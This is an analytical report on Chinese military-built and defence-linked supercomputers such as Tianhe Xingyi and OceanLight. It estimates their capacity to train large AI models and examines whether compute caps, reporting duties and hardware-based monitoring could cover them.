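# Military-Built Supercomputers in China and the Limits of Controls on AI Computing Power

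## Who runs the machines, and what a control on computing power is

China's armed forces have designed supercomputers for more than forty years. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), built the country's first supercomputer, Yinhe-1, in 1983 and later designed the Tianhe series. Most of the large Chinese machines that outsiders know about are in national supercomputing centres in cities such as Tianjin, Guangzhou, Wuxi and Shenzhen. These state-backed centres supply computer time to universities, government departments and firms. Other machines are in weapons laboratories and military test centres, and far less is publicly known about them.

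Engineers built these machines mainly for scientific simulation, but some of the hardware can also train large AI models. That makes them relevant to policies that try to govern AI by limiting computing power, requiring its owners to report it, or monitoring how they use it. The rules governments have adopted so far mostly address companies. Whether these rules, or proposals that go further, could cover a computer whose operator answers to a military command depends on what the machine can do, who runs it and how much an outsider can find out.

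### Two kinds of large computer

A supercomputer and a cluster of AI accelerators both consist of thousands of processors on one site, connected by a fast network so they can work on a single job. They differ in the precision of their arithmetic. Simulating airflow over a missile takes a long chain of steps in which rounding errors build up, so scientists use 64-bit numbers (FP64), which carry about sixteen significant digits. Neural networks can be trained with far less precise numbers, usually 16-bit (FP16) and increasingly 8-bit (FP8). An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 is a chip that devotes most of its capacity to this low-precision arithmetic, especially multiplying large tables of numbers together.

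So a machine has no single speed. Engineers count speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations on decimal numbers per second, and the count depends heavily on the precision. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on getting higher precision out of Huawei's AI chips, lists peak speeds for several processors, in trillions of FLOP/s:

| Chip | FP16 | FP64 | FP16 speed ÷ FP64 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 34 | 29 |
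| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 9.7 | 32 |
| Sunway SW26010-Pro | 55.3 | 14.0 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | 256 | none listed | – |

The SW26010-Pro is a Chinese supercomputer processor. On these figures, about 24,000 of them would match 10,000 H100s in FP64, but matching them in FP16 would take about 179,000. A Sunway machine that matched an H100 cluster on scientific work would therefore have roughly a seventh of the cluster's peak speed for AI.

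The TOP500, the twice-yearly public ranking of supercomputers, is a poor guide to AI capacity because it ranks machines by LINPACK, a test that solves linear equations in FP64. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku, which score similarly on LINPACK. Eagle is nearly seven times as fast in FP8 because it contains accelerators and Fugaku does not. The ranking is also voluntary, and the companies that own the largest AI clusters rarely enter. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimate that in early 2025 El Capitan, the American government machine that held first place until June 2026, had 22% of the computing performance of xAI's Colossus cluster. LineShine, the Chinese machine that replaced El Capitan in first place, came fourth on a benchmark closer to AI work, according to *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*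 (Reuters, 2026).

The two kinds of hardware are becoming less alike. Nvidia's B300, a recent accelerator, manages only about 1.3 trillion FLOP/s in FP64, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), a small fraction of what the older H100 delivers. That paper argues that software can rebuild FP64 accuracy from many low-precision operations, a technique known as Ozaki emulation, and Nvidia has adopted emulation as its official route to high-precision matrix arithmetic. If emulation worked for all scientific software, an AI cluster could also run weapons simulations, but the evidence so far is against that. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) found that ten of the eleven scientific applications and benchmarks it examined do not spend most of their time on the matrix multiplications that emulation can speed up. For now, a military that wants both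 simulation and AI training needs two sorts of chip, or one of the less common designs that handle both, and a control aimed at one sort may not affect the other.

### How much computing a training run takes

The size of a training run is a total in FLOP, not a speed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set out the usual estimate:

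training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

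For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, here 49 billion parameters. Only these active parameters count, so the estimate is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times too much.

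The estimate for the DeepSeek model falls just short of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula leaves out some of the computation, in particular the arithmetic that grows with the length of the texts. When Erben and colleagues checked it against a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its result was about 6% too low. A correction of that size would put the DeepSeek model over the threshold. The formula also excludes any training after the main run. Such an estimate can place a run within a factor of about two, which is too imprecise for a cap that depends on the second digit.

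An outsider who knows the machine but not the model can estimate the same total by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the software achieves. That share is usually between 20% and 60%. At 40%, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about four weeks for the DeepSeek run. A machine with an FP16 peak of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or one exaflop, would need a little over nine months at the same share. It would need twice as long at 20%, which is a reasonable guess for a computer optimised for other work. As a very rough yardstick for the Chinese machines, a few exaflops of FP16 speed are enough to train a strong model if the operator can use them well and dedicate them to one job for months. By DeepSeek's own account, V4 trailed the leading closed models by three to six months when it appeared.

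### Caps, reporting and monitoring

A **compute cap** forbids training runs or machines that exceed a stated amount of computing power. Several draft treaties on advanced AI contain one. A cap on machines is easier to check, because an inspector only needs to know that a machine exists and how large it is. To check a cap on training runs, the inspector also needs to know what the machine ran, since the same machine may forecast typhoons one month and train a model the next.

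**Compute reporting** is a duty to tell an authority about large machines or large training runs. The EU requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks if its model passes, or will pass, the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Reporting takes the authority little effort because the owner does the work, but it fails if the owner understates the figures or reports nothing. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems. To detect understatement, a regulator can compare the training compute estimated from the model's size with the figure estimated from the hardware, and question the owner if they differ by more than about tenfold. This doesn't help when the owner reports nothing, so the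 regulator also needs its own map of large clusters and their owners, which it might piece together from company announcements, chip sales, power use or satellite images.

The EU duty falls on providers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An army that trains a model for its own use and never offers it to anyone is not obviously a provider.

**Hardware-based monitoring** checks the use or location of computing power through features in the chip or devices attached to the machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms: chips that keep a protected log of their own activity, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power draw. An inspector could then learn what a machine ran without taking the operator's word for it, and ideally without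 seeing the operator's secrets. But many of these devices do not exist yet, and installing them requires either access to the building or control over the factory that makes the chips.

Baker and colleagues divide the work of verifying an international agreement to limit or report AI computing into three checks: that the declared uses of known machines are true, that all computing hours at known data centres are accounted for, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Meters cannot help with the third check, because they can only be attached to machines that have been found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore puts more weight on tracking chips from the factory onwards than on searching for hidden data centres.

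Their scheme could miss Chinese supercomputers, whose processors are hard to classify. To keep the work manageable, inspectors would sort chips into "AI chips" and the rest, and skip sites that hold only the rest. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count the processors in OceanLight, the newer Sunway supercomputer, because they work mainly as general-purpose processors but also support 16-bit (FP16) arithmetic. They decided to include the machine. A treaty's drafters could as easily decide that such processors are not AI chips, and inspectors could then skip a computer with a respectable FP16 speed.

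### Military-run, military-built and defence-linked machines

"Chinese military supercomputer" can mean several things, and a control that works for one may fail for another.

- A **military-run** machine is one that the armed forces operate themselves.
- A **military-built** machine is one that the armed forces designed but a civilian body hosts. The Tianhe computers in national supercomputing centres are the main examples.
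- A **defence-linked** machine belongs to a civilian institution with documented ties to defence work. The United States has put several national centres, among them Wuxi and Shenzhen, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, on the ground that they support military modernisation.

Public discussion often confuses designing a supercomputer with controlling its use. A Washington Post article that the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) republished calls the national centre in Tianjin "a lab run by" NUDT. The university designed the centre's Tianhe machines and has close ties to it, but designing the machines does not show that the university decides each day whose jobs they run. People also make the opposite mistake, citing a centre's civilian customers as proof that it has no military ones. An Entity List entry shows what the US government has concluded, usually with a sentence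 or two of reasons and no supporting documents.

### Closed sites

The clearest case of a military-run computer in the public record is at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center in Mianyang, Sichuan. According to the Post article, the centre says it has 18 wind tunnels, and public documents, former officials and analysts identify its director as a PLA major general, though its website shows him in civilian clothes. The centre unveiled a "petascale" supercomputer in May 2016, and its scientists published papers in 2018 and 2019 that describe calculations on processors from the Chinese chip designer Phytium. American officials and outside researchers connect the centre with hypersonic weapons, which the papers do not discuss. Chen's *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons* quotes a researcher at the state aerodynamics laboratory in Mianyang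 who complained that the computer behind a hypersonic project was a tenth as fast as its American counterpart.

None of this suggests a large AI machine. Petascale means at least 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (the Post article gives a figure a thousand times too low), and about thirty H100s would match the slowest petascale machine in FP64. But there is little evidence of what the centre has installed since 2016.

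Less is known about the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. Journalists found at least 34 papers in its published research over a decade that mentioned American semiconductors, and nuclear experts judged that at least seven could be relevant to maintaining a stockpile. The Hillsdale Collegian's *How American chips ended up at Chinese nuclear weapon facility* (2023), an article in an American student newspaper, adds that many of the chips went to the academy's laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions. This evidence shows that the academy does serious computing on foreign chips, but not how large any particular machine is or whether the academy takes orders from the PLA. Nuclear weapons laboratories need not belong to the armed forces. El Capitan, which the US government uses to maintain its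 own warheads, is in a Department of Energy laboratory, though inspectors would be kept out of that laboratory as well as the academy.

When a military-built computer is in a civilian centre, outsiders can often learn that it exists and who hosts it, and the host must keep some record of jobs to share out computing time. At a defence-linked centre, the dispute is mostly about whose jobs the machine runs. At a military-run site, the machine's existence, ownership and workload may all be secret, and the people who know them work for a command that does not ordinarily answer to a civilian regulator, let alone a foreign one. A control can be applied to such a machine if the command consents, if a higher authority in the same state orders it to, or if outsiders can find the machine or withhold its chips without anyone's permission. Even a rule that covered every military computer would not cover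 all military computing, because the army could rent time on a civilian cluster.

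## The Tianhe computers of the National University of Defense Technology

The Tianhe computers are named after a Chinese term for the Milky Way that means "sky river". The Next Platform, a trade publication that covers supercomputing, credits NUDT with designing and building every machine in the series.

| Machine | Year | Centre | Main processors | FP64 peak (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
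| Tianhe-1 | 2009 | Tianjin | Intel CPUs, AMD graphics chips | 1.2 |
| Tianhe-1A | 2010 | Tianjin | Intel CPUs, Nvidia graphics chips | 4.7 |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | Guangzhou | Intel CPUs and accelerators | 54.9 |
| Tianhe-2A | 2018 | Guangzhou | Intel CPUs, NUDT accelerators | 100.7 |
| Tianhe Xingyi | 2023 | Guangzhou | probably NUDT's MT-3000 | undisclosed |

Tianhe-1 came twenty-six years after Yinhe-1, and NUDT bought the processors for much of the Tianhe series from American companies. Tianhe-2, which led the TOP500 from 2013 until a Sunway machine overtook it, had 32,000 Intel CPUs and 48,000 Intel accelerators, connected by a network that NUDT supplied. When the US government stopped sales of the accelerators in 2015, NUDT replaced them with its own Matrix-2000, and Tianhe-2 became Tianhe-2A.

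The Guangzhou centre unveiled Tianhe Xingyi on 6 December 2023 without disclosing its size, its processor or a benchmark score. At the launch, Chinese media listed training large AI models among its intended uses. The trade press believes it uses the MT-3000, NUDT's newest known processor, and is the machine others call Tianhe-3, but no official source has confirmed either. The centre upgraded the system in 2025, again without publishing the technical details. In August of that year, *Tech foundation of future industries* (Li, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported that the centre had started a new line of work supporting the development of large AI models.

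### Who runs the machines and who uses them

NUDT does not appear to operate the Tianhe computers in the national centres, although writers often say that it does.

The best evidence is a 2023 procurement notice, quoted by The Next Platform, from a project that wanted to test wind-field software on MT-3000 chips. The project planned to buy 360,000 node-hours from the Tianjin centre without inviting other bids because, according to the notice, nobody else in China was then offering time on the chip. (Each node has one MT-3000 chip, so a thousand nodes would use up the order in 15 days.) The notice lists two systems at the centre, Tianhe-1A and a "new generation" Tianhe. So the centre sells time on a military-built machine much as a commercial data centre would. The Next Platform does not identify the buyer, and a wind-field calculation could serve a weather service, a wind farm or a missile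 range.

The roles in Guangzhou look similar. According to *Conceptual and Technical Challenges for High Performance Computing* (2020), NUDT developed Tianhe-2 and the national centre houses it. Published descriptions usually name Sun Yat-sen University, a civilian university, as the centre's operator. The national centre in Changsha, NUDT's home city, has an older Tianhe machine, and published descriptions usually name Hunan University, also civilian, as its operator. The legal owner of the hardware is harder to establish in all three cities.

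NUDT probably has more influence than an ordinary supplier. Few engineers outside the university can know the custom processors and network well enough to repair them, so the centres presumably depend on NUDT staff for maintenance and upgrades. That would give NUDT regular access to the machines, though not necessarily any say over whose jobs they run.

NUDT's researchers have also used the Tianhe computers themselves. For *A Benchmark Test of Boson Sampling on Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* (2016), a team from the university used 13,000 of Tianhe-2's 16,000 nodes in a single job to simulate boson sampling, a problem that physicists use to compare quantum computers with ordinary ones. The openly published work was basic physics, not weapons work, but it shows that a military university could get four-fifths of a civilian centre's machine for a job of its own.

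Other documented users are civilian. In *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used up to 8,192 nodes of a machine they call Tianhe-3 to simulate how the steel of a nuclear power reactor's pressure vessel degrades over its lifetime. They work at Tsinghua University, Peking University, Sun Yat-sen University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They trained their simulation's neural network on single Nvidia A100 chips and used the supercomputers only to run it.

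The claim that Tianhe machines run weapons calculations is an inference from NUDT's place in the PLA, the American Entity List and the fact that a computer able to model reactor steel can also model a warhead. The inference is plausible, and American officials may have intelligence that supports it. But without a public record of the machines' jobs, outsiders cannot tell whether military work takes 1% of the computing time or half.

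### The MT-3000 chip

Each MT-3000 has 16 general-purpose cores, which run Linux and manage the work, and four compute clusters, which do nearly all the arithmetic. Each cluster contains 24 digital signal processors, a type first developed for streams of data such as sound and radar. Each processor has one control core and 16 accelerator cores, so the chip has 1,536 accelerator cores in total. The clusters are almost separate computers, because each has its own memory and data can pass between them only through the general-purpose cores.

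The most detailed public tests of the chip on language models come from Beihang University, a civilian university in Beijing that does a large amount of defence research. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan and colleagues, May 2026) describes software for inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. *LifeTrain* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) covers training.

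Both papers give the peak FP16 speed of a cluster as about 8.1 trillion FLOP/s. This figure is not comparable with other chips' specifications because it uses a different way of counting operations. The papers' formulas and throughput tables show that the Beihang team counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, whereas chip makers normally count two. By the usual count, a cluster peaks at about 16.2 trillion FLOP/s and the whole chip at about 65 trillion. The chip's peak is slightly higher than that of the Sunway SW26010-Pro and about a fifteenth of that of an Nvidia H100.

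So the chip has a respectable amount of arithmetic for AI, but its memory is too slow to keep the arithmetic units supplied. A simple formula, which engineers call the roofline model, shows the size of the problem:

achievable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

A cluster can fetch about 30 gigabytes a second from its main memory. To sustain 8.1 trillion multiply-adds a second at that rate, software has to perform about 270 for every byte fetched. Nvidia's A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, needs only about 80, because its memory delivers 1,935 gigabytes a second.

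In Lu and colleagues' 32-bit example, the requirement is 135 multiply-adds per byte. If each signal processor uses only its small private memory, the largest blocks of numbers that fit allow about 15, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. They therefore keep larger blocks in a 6-megabyte memory shared by all 24 processors in a cluster, and broadcast each block of the model's weights to all of them at once instead of fetching it 24 times. With these changes and hand-written machine code, a cluster reached 70% of its FP16 peak on large matrix multiplications.

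Training adds two further problems, the first of which is memory capacity. Each cluster has 32 gigabytes of main memory, of which a training program can use about 20. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, the current estimate of how it should change, and a running average of past changes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs over 100 gigabytes before the program stores any intermediate results, so it has to be spread over several clusters.

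Those clusters then have to exchange data over links that are slower than the memory. Lu and colleagues measured about 3.7 gigabytes a second between clusters. At that speed, sending a 7-billion-parameter model's FP16 weights from one cluster to another takes three to four seconds. A training program that has to do this often will leave the chips idle.

### What the Beihang tests found

The inference tests used Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On the smallest model, ten MT-3000 chips generated 975 tokens a second from prompts of 512 tokens, compared with 584 for a single A800. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the MT-3000 chips generated 570 tokens a second and the A800 generated 310. On the models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, the MT-3000 and A800 systems performed roughly equally.

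These comparisons make the Chinese chip look better than it is. Lu and colleagues chose ten MT-3000s because their combined peak speed appeared to match one A800, but when multiply-adds are counted the same way for both, the ten chips have about twice the A800's peak. The A800 also ran DeepSpeed, which is not the fastest inference software for Nvidia hardware. The paper reports that the GPU systems failed on the 70-billion-parameter model, while the MT-3000s produced 64 tokens a second. The GPUs failed because they ran out of memory. The model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes and an A800 has 80, so adding one or two more A800s would have solved the problem.

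The tests show how much the machine's speed depends on software. On 12 clusters, the 7-billion-parameter model initially ran at about one token a second. After the team rewrote the basic operations and the scheduling, which took about ten thousand lines of code, it ran at 321 tokens a second. Before that work, anyone who judged the machine by how well it ran ordinary AI software would have concluded that it was useless for language models.

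For training, Lu and colleagues divided the model into a pipeline, in which each cluster, or small group of clusters, holds a few whole layers and passes its results to the next. Another common method, tensor parallelism, splits each layer between several chips, which then have to exchange results in the middle of every layer. On the MT-3000's slow links, training with tensor parallelism was about 20% slower than with the team's arrangement. They also moved other tasks, such as combining the changes from different copies of the model, into moments when a cluster would otherwise be waiting.

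The clusters also had too little memory to store all the intermediate results from each layer, which a training program normally keeps for when it works backwards through the network. The program therefore discards most of these results and recalculates them. The Beihang software does this early, during gaps in the pipeline. Recalculating at the last moment, as most training software does, made each step about a third longer.

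The table below shows results for four models. The tokens per second are measurements from the paper. The other two columns are calculated using six operations per parameter per token and the usual way of counting the chip's peak speed.

| Model | Clusters | Tokens per second | Estimated FLOP/s | Share of FP16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,024 | 112,791 | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 27% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 256 | 12,191 | 9.5 × 10¹⁴ | 23% |
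| Qwen2.5-32B | 256 | 5,268 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 25% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 96 | 233 | 9.6 × 10¹³ | 6% |

Using the paper's own peak figure would give a misleading 55% for the first share. The true figure of 27% is near the bottom of the normal range for training runs on Nvidia chips, which is a good result for a processor with such slow memory. The figure for the largest model is low mainly because of the set-up. The team was looking for the smallest number of clusters that could hold the model, and used a pipeline of 48 stages with only 16 small batches in each step, which leaves every stage idle about three-quarters of the time.

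The run on 1,024 clusters used 256 chips. It was 3.88 times as fast as the run on 256 clusters, which is 97% of a perfect fourfold increase.

In a separate test of accuracy, Lu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 1.028 billion tokens and compared the result with a run that used conventional scheduling. The two error curves never differed by more than 0.081%. At the reported speed of 29,070 tokens a second, this run would have taken about ten hours on 256 clusters, or 64 of NUDT's chips. Three reference runs on eight Nvidia A800s, each with different training software, were slower, at between 20,900 and 25,700 tokens a second.

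These experiments tested software and did not produce an important new model. The accuracy run used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Its final error was also too low for a model trained from scratch on only a billion tokens, so the team probably started with Meta's published weights. If NUDT has trained a large model of its own on this hardware, it has not widely publicized it.

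### How long a large training run would take

In the Beihang measurements, 256 chips sustained about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If Tianhe Xingyi has 160,000 chips, as The Next Platform believes, it is 625 times as large and would sustain about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at the same efficiency. About 7,200 H100s running at 40% of their peak would match that speed.

The number of chips is the weakest part of this estimate because the calculation behind it, though sound, relies on a rumour. The Next Platform worked backwards from a rumoured LINPACK benchmark score of 1.57 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. NUDT's published design puts 256 chips in a cabinet, and each chip has an FP64 peak of about 12.9 trillion FLOP/s. The university expected a large system to achieve about 75% of its peak on the benchmark. At that rate, 625 cabinets would score close to the rumoured figure.

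Press reports from the launch described Tianhe Xingyi as having double the performance of its predecessor, which suggests a much smaller machine. Twice Tianhe-2A's peak is about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which would take only about 15,500 chips. The Next Platform suspects a mistranslation, because it thinks a system of that size would not have been worth a launch. That is a guess about what Chinese officials would find worth announcing, and the centre may have wanted a newer machine for its industrial customers.

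Han and colleagues, who used a machine called Tianhe-3, describe it as having more than 110,000 nodes and an FP64 peak of 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. These figures don't quite match, because at the 11.5 trillion FLOP/s they give for each node, that peak would need about 139,000 nodes. It is also unclear whether the machine they used was in Guangzhou. The procurement notice shows that Tianjin had a computer with MT-3000 chips before Tianhe Xingyi was launched, so the trade press may have treated two machines as one. The evidence is fairly good that a Tianhe system with over 100,000 of these chips exists, but weaker that it is the one in Guangzhou. Any figure from before the 2025 upgrade may also be out of date for Guangzhou.

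The table shows how long training runs of different sizes would take with each number of chips, if the speed of the Beihang run scaled up perfectly.

| Chips | Basis for the number | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | The Next Platform's inference | 4 days | 41 days | 13 months |
| 110,000 | Minimum in Han and colleagues | 6 days | 59 days | 19 months |
| 15,500 | Press reports of "double" | 6 weeks | 14 months | 11 years |

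Real runs would take longer than these best-case times, mainly because of how the Beihang team scaled up its run. It added more copies of the model while keeping the work of each copy the same, so the amount of text in each training step grew with the number of chips. A step already covered 16.8 million tokens at 256 chips and would cover more than 10 billion at 160,000. The model's parameters change only once per step, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the 7-billion-parameter model would end after about 2,400 updates. Developers normally make hundreds of thousands, and with so few updates the model would learn little for the large amount of computing power used.

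An operator could avoid this by training a larger model, because each copy would occupy more chips and fewer copies would be needed. But a larger model needs either a longer pipeline, which requires more text per step to keep every stage busy, or individual layers split across the slow links. The operator could also give each copy less text per step, but the copies would then have to synchronise more often. A workable compromise probably exists at some thousands of chips. It is not known whether one exists at 160,000, and the published tests stop at 256.

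Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's would be harder still. They send each token to the parts of the network that will process it, which in a large model means constant traffic between chips. The Beihang team tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

Breakdowns also become more common as a job spreads over more hardware. *A Benchmark Test of Boson Sampling on Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* reports that errors became more frequent as the number of nodes rose, and that an attempted run on 14,000 nodes ended when a single node failed. Training software can save its progress and restart, but a run lasting weeks on a hundred thousand nodes would have to save and restart many times.

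The chips may also run more slowly in a full-size machine. The Beihang team's peak figures assume a clock speed of 1.8 gigahertz, but NUDT's paper rates the chip at 1.2 gigahertz. The speed per node that Han and colleagues report is close to NUDT's rating. A national centre also has other customers, who would notice if one job occupied the machine for six weeks.

If all this halved the speed, which does not seem pessimistic, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take nearly three months on 160,000 chips and over two years on 15,500. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be feasible with either number of chips.

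### How this compares with frontier models

Recent statements by Anthropic staff make it less clear that a machine like this is far too small to matter for the most advanced AI. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some took much less, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about four months on 160,000 MT-3000 chips with perfect scaling, or eight months at half that speed.

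The day after the announcement, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that this was very bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Some proposed agreements assume that inspectors will watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power such a model needs, more and more machines outside the inspection system will be large enough to train one. A commenter replied that Anthropic had written "most", so its largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶.

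The worry is reasonable, but Anthropic's figures are weak evidence of what NUDT could do with the same amount of computing power. Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to better algorithms, and believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A developer without those methods would get a weaker model from the same number of operations. Developers also need computing power for experiments before the final training run, and hardware that needs months for one run has little capacity left for them.

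DeepSeek is a better guide, because it is Chinese and has published its methods. Its V4 model is only months behind the best closed models. On the most generous assumptions, the largest estimated Tianhe could do the arithmetic to train V4 in about six weeks. But V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, the kind for which slow links matter most, so an army with access to DeepSeek's methods would do better to use them on a cluster of Nvidia or Huawei accelerators. A Tianhe would make sense as a second choice if other chips were scarce or secrecy mattered more than speed.

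A rule based on the size of the machine could easily fail to cover Tianhe Xingyi. Even with 160,000 chips, it would have a peak FP16 speed of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a tenth of the level at which the revoked American executive order required companies to report a cluster. A threshold on training runs could cover more, depending on where it is set. Anthropic described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it backed a Californian AI law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers, as IT之家 reports. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a Tianhe run would have to last more than a year before the rule applied.

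No threshold on training would affect an army that downloads a published model and runs it on a Tianhe. The Beihang software already runs a published 70-billion-parameter model this way on ten chips, and it would need only modest changes to run newer models of a similar design. Adapting an existing model to military data also takes far less computing power than training one from scratch.

NUDT could do work on that scale without a national centre. The 256 chips in the largest Beihang run would fill one cabinet of NUDT's published design. Ten cabinets in a military laboratory could do 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over eight months at the same efficiency. Because NUDT designs the processor itself and Chinese factories presumably make it, the cabinets would not appear in any foreign chip company's sales records.

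## The Sunway computers and the Wuxi centre

NUDT is openly part of the armed forces, but the status of the organisations behind Sunway (Shenwei in Chinese), China's other large family of home-grown supercomputers, is less clear. The best-known Sunway machine, TaihuLight, has been at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, a city west of Shanghai, since 2016 and led the TOP500 ranking four times in a row. A newer and much faster machine, OceanLight, has never appeared in the ranking, although its users have published extensively about it.

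### The organisations behind Sunway

The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC) almost certainly built TaihuLight. TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi* page and the Wuxi Municipal People's Government (2019) both name it as the manufacturer. *2018 年中国高性能计算机性能 TOP100 排行榜* (孙, 袁 and colleagues, 2018), a ranking of China's hundred fastest computers, lists NRCPC as the maker and the Wuxi centre as the host. NRCPC's name does not indicate a link to the army, and neither does the Beijing address its staff give in a paper on a later Sunway prototype (He, Chen and colleagues, *Scalability and efficiency challenges for the exascale supercomputing system*).

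The military connection is through a different body, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), an American export rule, Jiangnan is owned by the 56th Research Institute of the PLA's General Staff and its mission is to support military modernisation. The rule devotes only two sentences to this and cites no documents. It was also out of date, because the PLA had abolished its General Staff Department three years earlier. Other published accounts also describe Jiangnan as military, but they treat it and the 56th Research Institute as one body with two names and place it in the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

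The evidence that Jiangnan works on Sunway computers is more circumstantial:

- The American rule names Jiangnan, NUDT and the server maker Sugon as the three leaders of China's effort to build exascale computers, which can do at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The Next Platform describes the same three-way contest but has NRCPC where the rule has Jiangnan.
- Jiangnan engineers have written about how China's "many-core" processors, the type that Sunway machines use, should change to suit AI (李, 郑 and colleagues (2019), in *面向智能计算的国产众核处理器架构研究*). A Liu Xin appears among the authors of both this paper and the NRCPC one, but the name is very common.
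- Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores* states outright that Jiangnan develops the Sunway processors. Hu (2016), a Chinese chip designer, credits them to a national design centre in Shanghai.

The last two claims could both be true if Jiangnan plans the architecture and the Shanghai centre turns it into a chip, but that is a guess. Jiangnan very probably belongs to the PLA and probably helps to design Sunway hardware. It could be NRCPC's parent, its partner or the same people under another name. It is therefore fair to call TaihuLight "military-built", but doing so depends on an inference that isn't needed for the Tianhe machines.

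The Wuxi centre is civilian, and published descriptions usually name Tsinghua University as its operator. *织密算网 超算接入“寻常百姓家”可期* (杨, 2023), a newspaper report of a visit to the machine room, says TaihuLight has supported more than 1,000 projects in over 20 fields, including weather, medicine, manufacturing and aerospace. The centre had also set up a laboratory with China Mobile to make the computer easier for outside customers to use. The United States added the centre to its Entity List in 2021, citing concerns about weapons programmes (South China Morning Post, *China’s blacklisted supercomputer organisations*). As with the Tianhe centres, no public record shows how much of the work is military.

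### OceanLight's hardware

OceanLight has about 107,520 nodes, each with one SW26010-Pro processor. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made the processor with a 14-nanometre process, several generations behind the best available. TaihuLight's chip used a 28-nanometre process and peaks at 3.06 trillion FLOP/s in FP64. For its successor, NRCPC increased the number of cores by half, doubled the amount of data each core handles in one instruction and, by The Next Platform's calculation, raised the clock speed from 1.45 to 2.22 gigahertz. Together, these changes raised peak performance 4.6-fold, to 14.03 trillion FLOP/s.

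NRCPC also gave the chip separate circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, with a peak of 55.3 trillion FLOP/s. The combined peak of 107,520 nodes is 5.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, equal to the FP16 peak of about 6,000 H100s.

On paper the chip suits AI better than NUDT's MT-3000. Its memory delivers 307 gigabytes a second, so software has to perform about 90 multiply-adds for every byte fetched to keep the FP16 units busy. The MT-3000 needs about 270 and Nvidia's A800 about 80. The network is a weaker point because each group of 256 nodes, called a supernode, has only 48 links' worth of capacity to the rest of the machine. If every node sends data outside its supernode at once, each gets less than a fifth of its normal bandwidth.

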